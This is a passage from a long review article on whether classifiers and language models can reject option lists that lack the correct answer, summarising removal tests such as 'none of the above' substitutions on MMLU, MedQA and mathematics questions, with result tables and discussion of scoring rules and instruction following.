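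ZeroPoint's training data also differed from the usual kind because Marín removed the correct option from 30% of the lists and made "none" the right answer in those cases. To test how much the formula mattered, Marín trained several different final layers without changing the part of the model that reads the text. The table gives their results on 7,537 test cases, in percent. A forced choice counts as confident if the model gave it a probability of at least 0.9.

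| Final layer | Correct decisions | Correct option ranked first, when listed | Confident forced choices | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed zero | 69.7 | 76.0 | 5.2 | 23.8 |
| Fixed zero without subtracting one | 69.2 | 75.3 | 5.8 | 23.4 |
| Learned "none" class | 69.6 | 75.9 | 3.9 | 21.7 |
| Softmax with a threshold | 61.3 | 75.9 | 28.9 | 29.8 |

The first three layers trained on lists where nothing fitted, and they performed almost equally well. The softmax did not train on such lists, and it made 8.4 points fewer correct decisions than the fixed zero. It was just as good at ranking the correct option first, so the gap came from its inability to reject every option. Marín concludes that most of the gain came from the training lists. The experiment cannot fully separate the effect of the lists from that of the "none" answer, because a softmax over the options alone has no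 correct answer to learn from when nothing fits. It does show that the exact formula hardly matters when a layer has both.

The fixed zero had a clearer advantage in an earlier prototype. Marín measured how well it separated support tickets whose correct queue was on the list from tickets whose queue was missing, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The fixed zero scored 0.68 and the learned "none" class 0.60. For queues that had never been missing in training, the fixed zero scored 0.67 and the learned class 0.47. That difference would matter to a company whose customers raise problems nobody foresaw. But the prototype rejected 69% of the tickets that did have a correct queue, which would make it useless in practice. The table is the better guide to a working system, although the text-reading part had been trained with the fixed zero, which may give the fixed zero an advantage.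 With a text-reading part that had not been trained that way, the fixed zero led the learned class by about one point.

### Models that answer in words

The derivation does not show that an LLM can't reject a list. An LLM also computes a softmax, but over every token in its vocabulary, including the first token of "None of these", so it can always answer "none" or object in some other way. GPT-4o rejected about 80% of the incomplete lists in MCTest when the prompt offered "none-of-them", which would be impossible if the derivation applied.

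Whether an LLM reliably rejects lists with no correct option therefore has to be tested. Marín's results suggest that this may depend on how often its training included such lists. In *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) offer the similar explanation that developers have trained LLMs to choose the best option, but not to treat it as the only correct one. They did not test this by training a model differently.

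### The "least incorrect" hypothesis

Wang and colleagues tested the hypothesis that an LLM can consistently pick the right option while also judging some of the others correct. They used knowledge questions from MMLU and from MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, and first kept only those that a model answered correctly in every possible order of the options. Four options have 24 orders, so lucky guesses and a preference for a certain letter could not explain these successes.

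They then turned each option into a true/false item. A model that can recognize one option as right and the others as wrong should label that option true and the rest false. In a separate test, they replaced the correct option with "none of the above". The table shows the results on MMLU without worked examples, in percent. All the models are old, and GPT-4o was the strongest.

| Model | Accepted correct options | Rejected wrong options | Chose "none of the above" |
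|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.1 | 73.0 | 60.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 93.6 | 65.9 | 43.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 87.6 | 68.5 | 23.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 97.2 | 41.7 | 22.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 93.3 | 43.7 | 18.3 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 90.7 | 58.8 | 24.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 70.3 | 52.5 | 17.2 |

GPT-4o accepted 27% of the wrong options. If each question had three wrong options, it accepted at least one on between 27% and 81% of the questions, depending on how these errors were spread, even though it had answered those questions correctly 24 times out of 24. Llama 3 70B accepted more than half of the wrong options. On the medical questions, GPT-4o was more balanced, accepting 88.7% of the correct options and rejecting 80.2% of the wrong ones.

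These results partly support the hypothesis. GPT-4o clearly distinguished right from wrong options even when it judged them one at a time, accepting 95% of the right ones and 27% of the wrong ones. Its errors could come from a general tendency to say yes, which would not affect a choice between options because it would favor them all equally. The wording of the questions may also have contributed. If an exam asks for the best treatment, the second-best is a wrong option, but a doctor might hesitate to call it false. Wang and colleagues did not give the true/false items to people, so their results do not show how many of the "wrong" options a person would also accept.

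The "none of the above" scores also depend on more than how well a model judges options. Worked examples whose correct answer was "none of the above" raised GPT-3.5's score on this test from 23.7% to 48.5%, while worked examples of true/false items hardly changed how often it rejected wrong options (68.5% to 68.9%). The "none" examples seem to have made GPT-3.5 more inclined to choose "none", although it may simply have copied the answer they all shared. When Wang and colleagues instead replaced the correct option with meaningless characters and allowed the reply "no answer", GPT-4o gave that reply on 59.5% of the MMLU questions, almost the same as its score with "none of the above".

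Two further experiments used the questions that the models had got wrong. In one, the models had to select every option they considered correct. When GPT-4o selected several options on MMLU, they included the correct one 89.9% of the time and its original wrong choice 90.8% of the time. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model also saw the right answer as correct, but less so. But both figures would also be high if GPT-4o had selected nearly every option, and they don't report a rate for the remaining options. Llama 3 8B left out its earlier choice 30% of the time. If it had first chosen that option as the least incorrect of the four, it should have selected it again, so this looks more like inconsistency.

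In the other experiment, the researchers replaced the wrong option a model had chosen with meaningless characters. GPT-4o then answered 41.1% of those MMLU questions correctly. Random guessing among the three remaining options would give 33%, so most of these errors probably reflect missing knowledge rather than a close choice between two options.

### Tests on other questions and newer models

The tendency to accept wrong answers does not appear on every task. Song, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways*, gave GPT-4o 300 arithmetic word problems, each with a proposed answer. The model accepted 93.0% of the correct answers and rejected 97.3% of the wrong ones. On 300 puzzles about people and objects moving between places, it accepted 67.7% of the correct answers and rejected 97.0% of the wrong ones. Its errors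 on these puzzles were mostly rejections of correct answers, the opposite of the pattern on MMLU.

The wrong answers may explain the difference. For the arithmetic problems, Song and colleagues used random numbers with the right number of digits, which are usually far off, whereas exam writers choose wrong options to tempt people who half know the subject. The researchers also checked the models' reasoning by hand. On the puzzles where "false" was the right answer, GPT-4o answered 97.0% correctly but reasoned correctly on only 68.3%, so it often rejected a wrong answer without having worked out the right one. A model's ability to reject wrong options therefore depends heavily on how plausible they are, and BANKING77 is one of the harder cases because many of its intents overlap.

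Evidence from 2026 is thinner. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) rewrote 11,842 multiple-choice questions as true/false, fill-in-the-blank and open questions, with three wordings of each. A model counted as solving a question in a given format if it got at least two of the three wordings right. GLM4-32B, an open model well behind today's leaders, solved 89.9% of the questions in at least one format but only 26.0% in all four. Guessing widens this gap, because random answers would solve about half of the true/false questions.

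Their training experiment is more informative. Extra training on multiple-choice questions raised the multiple-choice accuracy of a smaller model, GLM4-9B, from 47.7% to 53.2%, but its true/false accuracy only rose from 62.6% to 63.5%. The same amount of training with some of the questions in all four formats raised true/false accuracy to 73.9%. Practice at choosing the best answer evidently did little to help the model judge whether an answer was correct. As with Marín's lists, the model needed examples of the judgement itself.

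*Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) tested newer models (GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek 3.2). They averaged 94% on multiple-choice questions with one answer and 87.5% on true/false questions, even though true/false questions are easier to guess. But there were only 32 questions of each type, and the true/false ones may simply have been harder. Neither of these 2026 studies reports true and false items separately, so we can't tell from them whether a leading model would still accept a quarter of the wrong options to questions it can answer.

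### What the list gives away

Knowing that a list contains the correct answer helps in finding it, most obviously by elimination. Suppose a student knows that three of four options are wrong and knows nothing about the fourth. If the list is certain to contain the correct answer, the fourth must be right. But if one list in five has no correct answer, the student should be only 50% confident in the fourth. Before elimination, the chance that the fourth option was right was 0.8 / 4 = 0.2, and the chance that all four were wrong was also 0.2. Only these two possibilities remain, and they are equally likely.

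Options can also give away the answer through their form. *Artifacts or Abduction* (Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, 2024) showed LLMs the options without the question. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, the models did better than always giving the most common answer, by up to 33 percentage points. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to find the correct option without the question. It reached 39% on MMLU, where chance is 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where chance is 10%. Without this training, it got 23% on MMLU-Pro.

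Some clues are crude. One physics question in MMLU-Pro has nine options with the unit J/K and one that is just "0", which is the correct answer. In a biology question, the correct option is by far the longest. GPT-4 Turbo wrote many of the extra wrong options in MMLU-Pro, and Chandak and colleagues suspect that options written by language models make such clues more common. Know-No's EquInfer questions may have the same problem, since GPT-4 wrote their three wrong options.

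A model that scores well without seeing the question is not always cheating, nor is the test always bad. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) gave 12 LLMs only the answer options, and all of them scored well above chance. GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions. The researchers then read the models' written reasoning. Some of it relied on superficial clues, but the models also recalled facts, ruled out options that were false in themselves and tried to guess the missing question. When models guessed the question on ARC, the guess matched the real question in 83% of cases where the answer was right and 9% of cases where it was wrong. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer, although these samples passed several standard checks.

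In one of their examples, a model that only compared the options with one another still chose one after the researchers removed the correct answer. The question was which object best demonstrates an exothermic reaction, one that gives off heat. The options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the car engine because it was the only item that did not belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced it with a gas stove, the model chose the glass bottle as the new odd one out. Every list has an item that differs most from the rest, so this method never leads to "none".

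These shortcuts explain less of the models' scores than one might expect. The leading models score above 90% on MMLU, while a model trained specifically to exploit the options reached 39%. A model that can answer without the question may still use the question when it has one. *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?* (2024) tested this with altered questions on which a model would do badly if it relied on the options alone. The models' rankings did not change enough to suggest that any model ranked where it did mainly because of such shortcuts.

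BANKING77 offers the same 77 intents as options for every message, so a model that couldn't see the message could do no better than always naming the most common intent. Shortcuts that rely only on the options can inflate scores on multiple-choice exams, but not on classification with fixed labels.

### The number of options

Longer lists make a relative judgement harder, because each added option is another chance to go wrong. Khan, Tiwari and Kumar R (2026), in *Rigel-Ladon*, measured this in Laya, a small open decision model. They kept the text the same and added wrong options one at a time, so that any change in accuracy came from the list. For *K* options, accuracy *A* closely followed the formula

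$$\log\frac{A}{1-A} = a - c\,\log(K-1)$$

If all wrong options were equally strong rivals, *c* would be 1, and doubling their number would halve the odds of a correct answer. The measured values were between 0.68 and 0.88, so accuracy fell more slowly. For example, when a version of Laya sorted messages to a personnel department, it got 97% right with two options and 86% with twelve. With equally strong rivals, accuracy would have fallen to 76%. One close rival usually lowered accuracy more than several distant ones. The formula was less accurate for long lists drawn from a pool of 35 labels that mixed several unrelated classification tasks, where it was off by 5 to 11 points.

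Khan and colleagues also found that adding options changed the ratio between the probabilities of two existing options. In a softmax with fixed scores, that ratio depends only on the two options' own scores. But Laya reads all the options together, so adding options can change the scores themselves. Each doubling of the list multiplied the odds of the correct option over a given rival by between 1.3 and 7.9, measured on the model's raw scores. The gap between two scores therefore depends partly on the rest of the list, and a probability of 0.94 with three options does not mean the same as 0.94 with thirty.

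LLMs show a similar decline, though its size varies greatly. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) reports that accuracy fell across tasks and model families as lists grew to 640 options. For Llama 3.1 8B, some methods, such as step-by-step reasoning and comparing options in pairs, raised accuracy, but none stopped the decline. *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (2026) found that Gemini 3 Pro, which had almost perfect accuracy with four options (99.98%), still scored 98.98% with a hundred.

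Judging each label separately avoids the competition between options, but the errors add up. Suppose a model wrongly accepts an unsuitable label 2% of the time, and its errors are independent. In BANKING77, where each message has 76 unsuitable intents, it would accept at least one of them for 78% of messages. If the gold label is missing from the list, the model must correctly reject all 76 labels, whereas with the full list it only has to rank the gold label above the others.

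ZeroPoint has a milder form of this problem. Unsuitable options rarely have a depth of exactly zero, so their small weights add up. In a test where half of the CLINC150 requests had no correct option on the list, ZeroPoint made the right decision 90.5% of the time with 20 options and 68.2% with 150. Among the requests without a correct option, the listed options together outweighed "none" 6% of the time with 20 options and 74% with 150.

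## Tests that remove the correct answer

A removal test deletes the correct answer to an ordinary question or replaces it with "none of the above." Know-No was one such test, but most others use exam questions. Models' scores nearly always fall, often by a lot. Xu and colleagues would call this a failure to reject, because the model could find the right answer when it was listed but picks a wrong one when it isn't.

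Three other explanations are possible. The model may never have known the answer, and picked it from the full list by luck or elimination. It may have memorised which option goes with the question, which doesn't help once that option is gone. Or it may avoid the phrase "none of the above" because exam writers mostly use it as a wrong option. The tests differ in how many of these explanations they rule out.

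### Twenty-eight models on MMLU

Tam and colleagues gave 28 LLMs three versions of the same MMLU questions and let them reason step by step. The first version was the original. In the second, "none of the above" replaced a randomly chosen wrong option, and in the third, it replaced the correct answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of the models.

| Model | Original | "None" replaces a wrong option | "None" replaces the correct answer |
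|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 93.4 | 86.2 | 59.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90.8 | 85.2 | 65.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 89.2 | 82.8 | 48.7 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 80.2 | 76.0 | 20.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.5 | 71.8 | 31.6 |
| Average of all 28 | 73.8 | 67.4 | 35.0 |

The average score fell by 39 points when "none" was the correct answer. Gaps in knowledge probably explain only part of that drop. A model that guesses at random among four options whenever it can't identify the answer must identify about 65% of the answers to score 73.8% (0.65 + 0.35/4 ≈ 0.74). If it chose "none" whenever the answer it could identify was missing, and never as a guess, it would still score 65%, a drop of about nine points. Real models also have partial knowledge, such as recognising an answer they could not have produced, so gaps in knowledge may account for more than nine points. But by the same calculation, Gemini 2.0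 Flash could identify about 91% of the answers, and it scored only 59% when "none" was correct.

When "none" replaced a wrong option, all 28 models scored slightly worse, even though removing a tempting wrong answer should have made the questions easier. The most likely reason is false rejections, in which a model picks "none" although the correct answer is listed. These also show that the models did not simply refuse to pick "none".

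The drop was smallest in mathematics. It was 14.6% for mathematical reasoning and 48.1% for business ethics in the paper's abstract, but 18% for college mathematics and 66.3% for business ethics in the text. Tam and colleagues suggest that a model calculates the result of a mathematics problem before looking for it on the list, so it is obvious when the result is missing. In business ethics, the model has to compare the options, and the best wrong option can look right.

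### When another option is still correct

The business ethics questions may also be less suitable for a removal test if, like some BANKING77 messages, they have a second defensible answer. Tam and colleagues give the example of a question on the name for an unborn animal that already has the basic structure of its kind. The gold label is "a fetus", and the other options are a zygote, a blastocyst and an embryo. A sensible student would choose "an embryo", the stage just before a fetus, if the gold label were removed.

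To exclude such questions, they had GPT-4o check whether each question had a single definite answer and whether its options were stages or degrees of the same thing. It judged about 73% of the science and engineering questions suitable, but only 50% of the social science questions. The filter was rough, agreeing with human judgement on 72.4% of a sample of 200 questions. (The paper also reports a chance-corrected agreement of 0.82, but correcting for chance cannot raise agreement, so one of the two figures must be wrong.) Some of the 39-point drop therefore probably comes from questions where the models' "wrong" choice was defensible.

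In a stricter test, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took 100 questions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical exam questions, and replaced each correct answer with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right answer for only 68 of them. On those 68, scores fell from 92.6% to 83.8% for DeepSeek-R1, from 95.6% to 79.4% for OpenAI's o3-mini and from 80.9% to 42.6% for Llama 3.3 70B. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o lost between 26 and 37 points, although the paper's text and table differ on which model lost how much.

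So the drops do not come only from bad questions, but the sample is small. DeepSeek-R1's drop was six questions, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 19 points. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini had the smallest drops, and both are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasoned through the cases would have kept its score, because the medical facts had not changed. But the alteration required models to judge whether each option was acceptable instead of which was best, and the second-best treatment is not always clearly wrong.

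### Memorised answers

Bedi and colleagues took the method from *None of the Others* (2025), by Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, who designed it to separate reasoning from memory. They reasoned that a model may have seen a question and its answer in training, but it cannot have learned to connect that question with "None of the other answers", so it has to understand the subject well enough to rule out the other options before choosing that phrase.

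The researchers altered 13,346 MMLU questions and 950 questions from Spanish university entrance exams, and tested models on both sets in English and Spanish. They gave the models no worked examples and didn't ask them to reason step by step. Accuracy fell by 10% to 92.5% of its original value, depending on the model, exam and language. On MMLU in English, o3-mini fell from 89% to 65%, GPT-4o from 84% to 58%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 40% and GPT-3.5 from 66% to 9%.

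If memory explains the drops, they should be larger for questions that the models are more likely to have seen. MMLU is public, while the Spanish entrance exam questions have never been online, and the average drop was indeed larger on MMLU (57% against 50%). But the two exams also differ in subject and difficulty. Comparing languages is fairer, because the questions are the same and only the original version is likely to be in the training data. On both exams, the average drop was slightly larger in translation than in the original language. It was 58.4% in Spanish against 56.9% in English for MMLU, and 50.2% in English against 49.8% in Spanish for the Spanish entrance exam. The paper's own averages therefore contradict its statement that models fall more on the original versions.

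Memorisation is also a poor explanation for why a model chooses a wrong option when the correct one has been removed. A model that remembers the answer has the information it needs to notice that the answer is missing. Memorisation would lead to a wrong choice only if the model could recognise the correct option when it was shown but could not recall it.

Bad questions probably explain some of the drop instead. Sánchez Salido and colleagues removed only questions whose options already included a phrase like "none of the above", so questions like the one about the fetus stayed in. Between a quarter and a half of the questions, depending on the field, were unsuitable by Tam and colleagues' criteria.

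Percentage drops can also make weak models look better than they are. Llama 2 7B's accuracy on MMLU fell from 40% to 29%, a relative drop of 27.5%, which was smaller than GPT-4o's. But its starting accuracy was not far above the 25% that random guessing would give.

### The phrase "none of the above"

GPT-3.5's score of 9% is far below chance. Sánchez Salido and colleagues suspect that models have learned from exams that "none of the others" is rarely correct. If so, GPT-3.5 may have identified the other options as wrong and still avoided that answer. But a model that always picks the option most closely related to the question would also score below chance, because it would never choose "none of the others", whatever it had learned from exams.

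One way to tell the two apart is to change the wording. Tam and colleagues tried four phrases on three models, and all three chose "Answer not found" least often. Llama 8B chose it 13.4% of the time, compared with 32.3% for "None of the above". GPT-4o mini's rate ranged from 37.6% to 49.4% across the four phrases. Song and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 chose "None of the above" on 32.3% of five-option arithmetic problems where it was correct, compared with 16.7% for "Something else". With eleven options, the difference almost vanished (12.0% and 11.3%). Wording can therefore double a model's score, so a test with only one phrase is not a precise measurement. But "None of the above", the familiar exam phrase, had the highest average of the four that Tam and colleagues tried, which would be surprising if exams had taught the models to avoid it.

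The strongest evidence against an aversion to the phrase "None of the above" is that two models chose it far more often when the other options were obviously wrong. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Atabuzzaman, Alomari and Thomas, 2026) tested two small open models that accept images as well as text, asking them to match photographs of birds and dogs to one of four descriptions of closely related species or breeds. After the researchers replaced the correct description with "None of the above", Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose "none" for 3.2% of the birds and 3.8% of the dogs, and InternVL 2.5 8B chose it for 17.7% and 33.5%. In an easier set of dog questions, the wrong options had nothing to do with dogs, and both models chose "none" almost every time.

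*When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) reports the same contrast for Jev and other decision models. The models selected "none of the above" 93% to 100% of the time when the options were random choices from elsewhere in the dataset, but only 7% to 37% of the time on lists from a set of European Court of Human Rights cases. Plausible wrong options make whole lists harder to reject, as they did single answers in the true/false tests.

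When the wrong options are close to the correct answer, a model's confidence is a poor guide to whether the correct answer is missing. On the court cases with no correct answer and no "none" option, the decision models still gave their chosen answer an average probability of 0.74 to 0.87. On MMLU, the probability GPT-4o mini gave its selected option fell by only 0.03 on average when "none" became the correct answer. *When No Answer Is Correct* (2026) also found that six video question-answering models were almost as confident in a wrong option as they had been when the correct one was listed, and that they gave "none of the above" a probability close to zero.

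Atabuzzaman and colleagues also tested for false rejections by keeping all four original options and adding "None of the above" as a fifth. InternVL's accuracy on birds fell from 61.4% to 55.7%. When they blurred the photographs, InternVL chose "none" 85% to 97% of the time, although the correct description was still listed, while Qwen chose it only 5% to 10% of the time. InternVL's replies are false rejections by the definition used in these tests, but the model had no other way to indicate that it could not identify the bird, and a person might have used the option the same way.

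### Correct working and a wrong choice

The results so far do not show whether a model had worked out the answer before it picked a wrong option. Song and colleagues examined this directly by marking the models' reasoning by hand on their 300 arithmetic problems. In this version, each problem had five options, and the last, "Something else", was always correct. The other options included numbers 5% and 20% away from the true answer.

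GPT-3.5 reasoned correctly on 80.0% of the problems but chose "Something else" on only 16.7%. So on at least 63% of the problems, it calculated the right number but did not choose "Something else" when that number was not listed. Missing knowledge cannot explain these errors, in which the model often picked the listed number closest to its own result.

GPT-4o no longer had this problem. It reasoned correctly on 92.7% of the problems and chose "Something else" on 97.7%. Some of that five-point gap came from problems where it made a mistake, found that its wrong result was not on the list either, and so chose "Something else". The gap was much larger on the 300 puzzles about people and objects, where GPT-4o chose "Something else" 83.7% of the time but reasoned correctly only 41.8% of the time. Removal tests can therefore also overstate a model's ability.

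### Questions a model always gets right

Kim and Jung checked both the questions and what each model knows. They started with 1,237 mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, each with ten options. They used ChatGPT and Gemini to help look for questions with a wrong gold label or a second correct option, but made the final decisions themselves.

One question asks for the ratio of toucans to parrots in a zoo with 15 toucans and 60 parrots. The gold label is "1:04", evidently a garbled 1:4, but another option, "15:60", is the same ratio. If a tester deletes "1:04", a model that chooses "15:60" is still right. Kim and Jung dropped 72 questions because another option might be correct and 47 because of problems with the gold label, which left 1,118.

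Filtering out the faulty questions lowered GPT-5's rate of forced choices from 17.5% of the lists (about 216 of 1,237) to 11.6% (about 130 of 1,118). Roughly 40% of its apparent failures had come from the 10% of questions that were faulty. Other removal tests with unchecked questions may overstate the problem by a similar amount.

Kim and Jung asked each model every question three times with the full list of ten choices. They then deleted the correct answer and let the model reply with one of the nine remaining letters or with "ABSTAIN". They told the model that a correct answer earned 4 points, a wrong one lost 1 point and "ABSTAIN" scored 0, and that it should answer "ABSTAIN" if none of the choices was correct. All models wrote out their reasoning before answering. The table gives all results as percentages, and its last column covers only the questions that the model had answered correctly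 all three times.

| Model | Reasoning setting | Correct with full list | Rejected list after deletion | Rejected list, questions always right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mathematics* | | | | |
| GPT-5 | low | 98.3 | 88.4 | 89.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | low | 97.5 | 85.6 | 87.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | medium | 96.7 | 79.3 | 80.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | low | 96.5 | 83.8 | 86.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | low | 96.2 | 90.1 | 90.9 |
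| GPT-4.1-mini | none | 95.3 | 69.0 | 72.4 |
| GPT-5-nano | low | 94.1 | 81.1 | 84.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | on | 91.4 | 89.0 | 91.4 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | none | 78.1 | 47.8 | 54.5 |
| *Mixed subjects* | | | | |
| GPT-5-mini | low | 94.0 | 53.5 | 57.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | on | 75.9 | 59.7 | 67.3 |

In mathematics, most models rejected at least 79% of the lists that lacked the correct answer, far more than the models of 2024 did on most of the earlier tests. These rates were still below their ordinary accuracy, by 10 points for GPT-5 and 17 for Claude Sonnet 5. Counting only questions that a model always got right reduced the gap only slightly, so missing knowledge is a minor cause here. The models are also unlikely to have been avoiding an exam phrase, since "ABSTAIN" was not one of the options and rarely appears in exams. The figure for Qwen3-8B is less reliable because, with the correct answer removed, 21%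 of its replies exceeded the length limit and did not count.

The GPT-5, Claude and Gemini models did not run at their highest reasoning settings, and more reasoning might help them. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did much worse when the prompt told it to answer without any explanation. Its accuracy with the full list fell from 96.5% to 55.4%, and the share of lists without the correct answer that it rejected fell from 83.8% to 18.4%. Even on questions it had always got right under that prompt, it rejected only 30.5% of these lists. GPT-5-mini, which can reason before it writes its reply, barely changed.

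On 340 four-option MMLU questions from mixed subjects, GPT-5-mini got 94.0% right when the correct answer was listed, but rejected only 53.5% of the lists when it was removed. Kim and Jung had started with 400 questions and dropped 60 after the same kind of check. They warn against comparing these results directly with those for the mathematics questions, because the two sets differ in subject matter, size and the number of options left after the deletion. But the difference between the sets fits Tam and colleagues' finding of small drops in mathematics and large ones in subjects where a model cannot calculate the answer.

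Two of GPT-5-mini's replies to a question about the sum of an infinite series show how a model can choose a wrong answer when the correct one is missing. With the full list of options, the model calculated 1.58198 and chose 1.581. With 1.581 removed, it calculated 1.58198 again, noted that the closest remaining option was 1.618, and chose that.

The other question is equivalent to asking how large a group must be before it is certain to contain either three people who all know each other or two who do not. The answer is 3. After the correct choice was deleted, the model wrote that the answer was 3 and that 3 was not among the choices. It then cited a better-known problem, about three mutual acquaintances or three mutual strangers, whose answer is 6, and concluded that 6 must be the intended answer. In both cases, the model found the right answer and identified it as missing. Its error was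 to treat the list as if it had to contain an acceptable answer, even though the prompt had said otherwise.

### When guessing pays

The scoring rule lets one work out when a guess is worthwhile. Let *q* be the probability that the chosen option is correct. A guess then has an expected score of

$$4q - 1(1-q) = 5q - 1$$

which is above zero, the score for abstaining, when *q* is more than 0.2. In general, if a correct answer earns *r* points and a wrong one costs *c*, answering pays when

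$$q > \frac{c}{r+c}$$

Kim and Jung also tried penalties of 0.5 and 2 points, which put the break-even probability at 11% and 33%. A model that based its answers on expected score should make fewer forced choices as the penalty rises. GPT-5-mini made them on 13.1%, 12.8% and 13.2% of the questions that it always got right, and the other models' rates changed just as little. Either the models assigned their chosen option a probability above 33%, or the penalty did not affect their choices.

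Another version of the prompt left out the sentence about none of the choices being correct. It stated the scores, allowed abstaining and instructed the model to maximise its expected score. With this prompt, the rate of forced choices on always-right questions rose from 12.8% to 23.5% for GPT-5-mini, from 9.1% to 31.2% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 45.5% to 75.7% for GPT-4.1-nano.

Kim and Jung count all of these as errors, since no option could earn any points. But the models were not told this. The prompt offered 4 points for a correct answer, and exam questions nearly always have one. If a student makes a mistake on 3% of questions, and 1% of the lists lack the correct answer, the student's result will be missing from the list about 40 times in 1,000 questions. About 30 of those cases will be due to a mistake and 10 to a faulty list, assuming that a mistaken result never matches one of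 the wrong options. The correct answer is therefore on the list three times out of four. The student should pick an option if the chance of finding the correct answer when it is listed, for example by checking the calculation again, is more than 27% (0.2/0.75). A model given only the scoring rule can therefore reasonably distrust its own result more than the list.

The number of options also affects whether guessing is worthwhile. In the mathematics test, nine options remained after the deletion, so a blind guess had at most an 11% chance of being right and was never worth making. In the mixed-subject test, only three remained. A blind guess there was worth making if the model assigned more than a 60% probability to the answer being on the list, since the guess would then have more than the 20% chance of being right needed to break even. The prompt for that test included a warning that there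 might be no correct choice, but an uncertain model could still have guessed for the points. This may account for some of GPT-5-mini's forced choices on mixed subjects, though it is a weaker explanation for those on questions the model always got right.

Kim and Jung also tried telling the models to abstain when unsure. This worked about as badly as stating only the scores. Forced-choice rates were 21.5% for GPT-5-mini and 32.5% for Gemini 3 Flash. A model that has calculated 1.58198 and does not find it on the list may be sure that no option is right, so the instruction does not apply. Of the three prompts, only the one with instructions for when no choice is correct tests rejection fairly.

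### Counting both kinds of error

Kim and Jung allowed "ABSTAIN" only after deleting the correct answer, so a model that abstained far too readily would have done well. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* avoids this problem by measuring forced choices and false rejections on the same set of questions. The researchers took questions from QuALITY, a reading test based on long passages, and removed those that models could answer without the passage. They then deleted the correct answer from two of every five remaining questions.

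One version of the test listed "none of these" as an option, while the other mentioned only in the instructions that the model could answer "none". The models answered directly, with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting. The table gives percentages for seven of the eleven models.

| Model | Correct on ordinary test | Forced choices, "none" in instructions | Forced choices, "none" printed | False rejections, "none" printed |
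|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95.5 | 12.0 | 10.3 | 18.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 91.6 | 17.3 | 12.0 | 27.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 87.7 | 30.0 | 24.2 | 16.4 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 86.3 | 49.7 | 33.7 | 13.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.7 | 77.7 | 52.2 | 10.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.6 | 57.2 | 44.0 | 13.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.9 | 97.5 | 45.7 | 18.9 |

Every model picked a wrong answer less often when "none of these" was printed as an option. Qwen3-8B almost never rejected a list when only the instructions allowed it, but did so more than half the time when the option was printed. This is the opposite of what an aversion to the phrase would produce. A test without the printed option can therefore make a small model look nearly incapable of rejecting a list when it is not.

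Gemini 3.8 Flash, the most accurate model in the test, chose a label from only 10.3% of the lists that lacked the correct answer. It more often made the opposite error, rejecting 18.0% of the lists that did contain the correct answer. The claim that LLMs pick a label whatever the list contains is no longer true of models like this one.

False rejections also change how the models compare. Gemini 3.6 Flash made forced choices about half as often as Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (12.0% against 24.2%), but it wrongly rejected more complete lists, so the two error rates add up to about the same for both models (39 and 41 points). Most of the difference in forced choices comes from how readily the models answer "none", but a test that only removes answers would make it look like a difference in discriminative ability.

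Forced choices become somewhat more common again when the questions are harder. In another version of the test, Gemini 3.8 Flash had to match several questions to one shared list of options that lacked some of the correct answers. It made forced choices on 17% of the unanswerable questions from QuALITY, 31% of those from MMLU-Pro and 38% of those from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. With reasoning switched off, it also got fewer of the answerable questions right on GPQA than on QuALITY, so missing knowledge probably plays a larger part there than in Kim and Jung's mathematics test.

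## Whether models cannot reject a list or are following instructions

Suppose a prompt asks for the sum of 0 and 0, offers 1 and 4 as options A and B, and ends with "Respond solely with A or B". A model that replies "A" is wrong but has followed the instruction, so its reply does not show whether it could tell that 1 was wrong. The same objection applies to every removal test that demands one of the listed labels, including the version of Know-No without a hint.

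Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024) give this example in *Wait, that's not an option*, and they think the model has failed anyway. In their view, a helpful assistant works out what the user wants, and someone who asks for a sum wants the right sum. They call the willingness to override a bad instruction "reflective judgment".

That is a reasonable standard for an assistant, although a developer whose program accepts only "A" or "B" might disagree. But it does not answer the objection, because a model can follow an instruction to choose from a list it should have rejected and still be able to distinguish the classes perfectly. Following the instruction is therefore not evidence that classification scores overstate what models can tell apart.

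### Two wrong sums and three instructions

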